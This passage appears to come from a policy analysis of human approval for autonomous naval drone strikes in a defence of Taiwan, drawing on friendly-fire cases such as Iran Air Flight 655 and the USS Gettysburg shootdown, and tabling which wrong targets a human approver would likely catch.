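China would have a strong reason to imitate a recall signal, because a forged one would switch off the defence. Each drone would need its own secret code, so that capturing one didn't reveal the codes for the rest. Submerged vehicles wouldn't receive a radio signal, and a recall would work only some of the time for aerial drones. A short search limit is cruder, but it doesn't depend on a signal reaching the drone.

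### Mistakes that people approved

The worst known case of an approved attack on the wrong target in these conditions is the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 by the USS Vincennes. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when the airliner took off towards it. About seven minutes later, missiles fired with the captain's approval destroyed the airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's recorded data showed the airliner climbing, but crew members had reported it descending towards them.

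More recently, on 22 December 2024, the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook two American fighter jets over the Red Sea for antiship missiles and fired at both, Task & Purpose reports. They destroyed one, whose crew ejected, and narrowly missed the other. They tracked a third friendly aircraft without firing. The strike group had just shot down two Houthi antiship missiles and two attack drones, according to The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*, so the ship's crew was expecting more attacks.

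Jamming can't explain it, since ships in such a group stay linked by radar and radio (Fortune, 2024). According to a statement quoted by Janes, the navy's investigators blamed too little training together, poor cohesion in the group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning people who would speak up.

The group was also slow to stop. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* describes how the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly markings on what the crew had labelled a missile, and a voice on the radio then said "Stop shooting at us." For almost five minutes, the officer in charge of the watch gave no order to hold or cease fire. In the middle case, another 333 drones would be released during a five-minute delay.

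In March 2026, during the war with Iran, a Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot reportedly shot down three American F-15E fighters. NDTV's *US F-15 Fighters Shot Down By Kuwaiti F-18 That Launched 3 Missiles* relays this from the Wall Street Journal. JNS's *Kuwait shot US pilots down in 'apparent friendly fire,' American military says* (2026) quotes a Central Command statement that blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses" and did not mention a jet. If the Journal's account is right, one person made the same error three times. All six crew members survived. Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace at the time, and one had killed six American soldiers the day before.

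Naval missiles have hit the wrong ship too. In May 2020, an Iranian frigate fired a missile during an exercise and hit the Konarak, an Iranian support vessel that had put out the practice target and was still close to it. Nineteen sailors died. People had approved the launch and knew where both vessels were supposed to be.

These cases show a pattern in how human approval fails. People who have just been attacked, and who expect another attack, see what they expect. The cases don't give an error rate, because nobody publishes how many times crews correctly held their fire. Three of them also involved aircraft, which leave crews less time to decide than ships do.

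### What an approver would catch

A person helps most when the picture shows something the drone's radar can't detect. The table assumes that the person has a live picture from the drone and enough time to look at it.

| What the drone is about to hit | Would an approver stop it? |
|---|---|
| Hospital ship | usually, because the markings are visible |
| Ship taking survivors on board | often, if the lifeboats can be seen |
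| Small boat with a large radar reflector | often, because the boat is much smaller than its echo |
| Ship already out of action | sometimes, since the damage may not show |
| Militia boat posing as a fishing boat | would probably refuse a lawful attack |
| Ferry carrying only civilians | rarely, because it looks the same as one carrying troops |
| Vessel wrongly marked hostile on the shared map | rarely, if the approver trusts the map |
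| Any ship after a ceasefire | yes, if the news and the order both get through |

When the evidence is wrong, an approver who looks at the same evidence repeats the error. A second person with different information is more useful. On the Gettysburg's side, a lawyer looking at the markings gave the first warning that something was wrong.

Software can also check a person's decision to attack. Neutral merchant ships normally broadcast their identity, and a drone with a small receiver could turn away from any ship on a neutral list, even if someone had approved the attack. China could copy those broadcasts, so Taiwan might want to restrict the check to ships whose positions it had recorded before the war. The check would work without a communications link.

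An officer who had to approve an attack at launch would lose most of this advantage, because they would have no picture of the ship. They could still keep drones away from a hospital ship's announced position, or hold them back because of a ceasefire, but they couldn't see any lifeboats.
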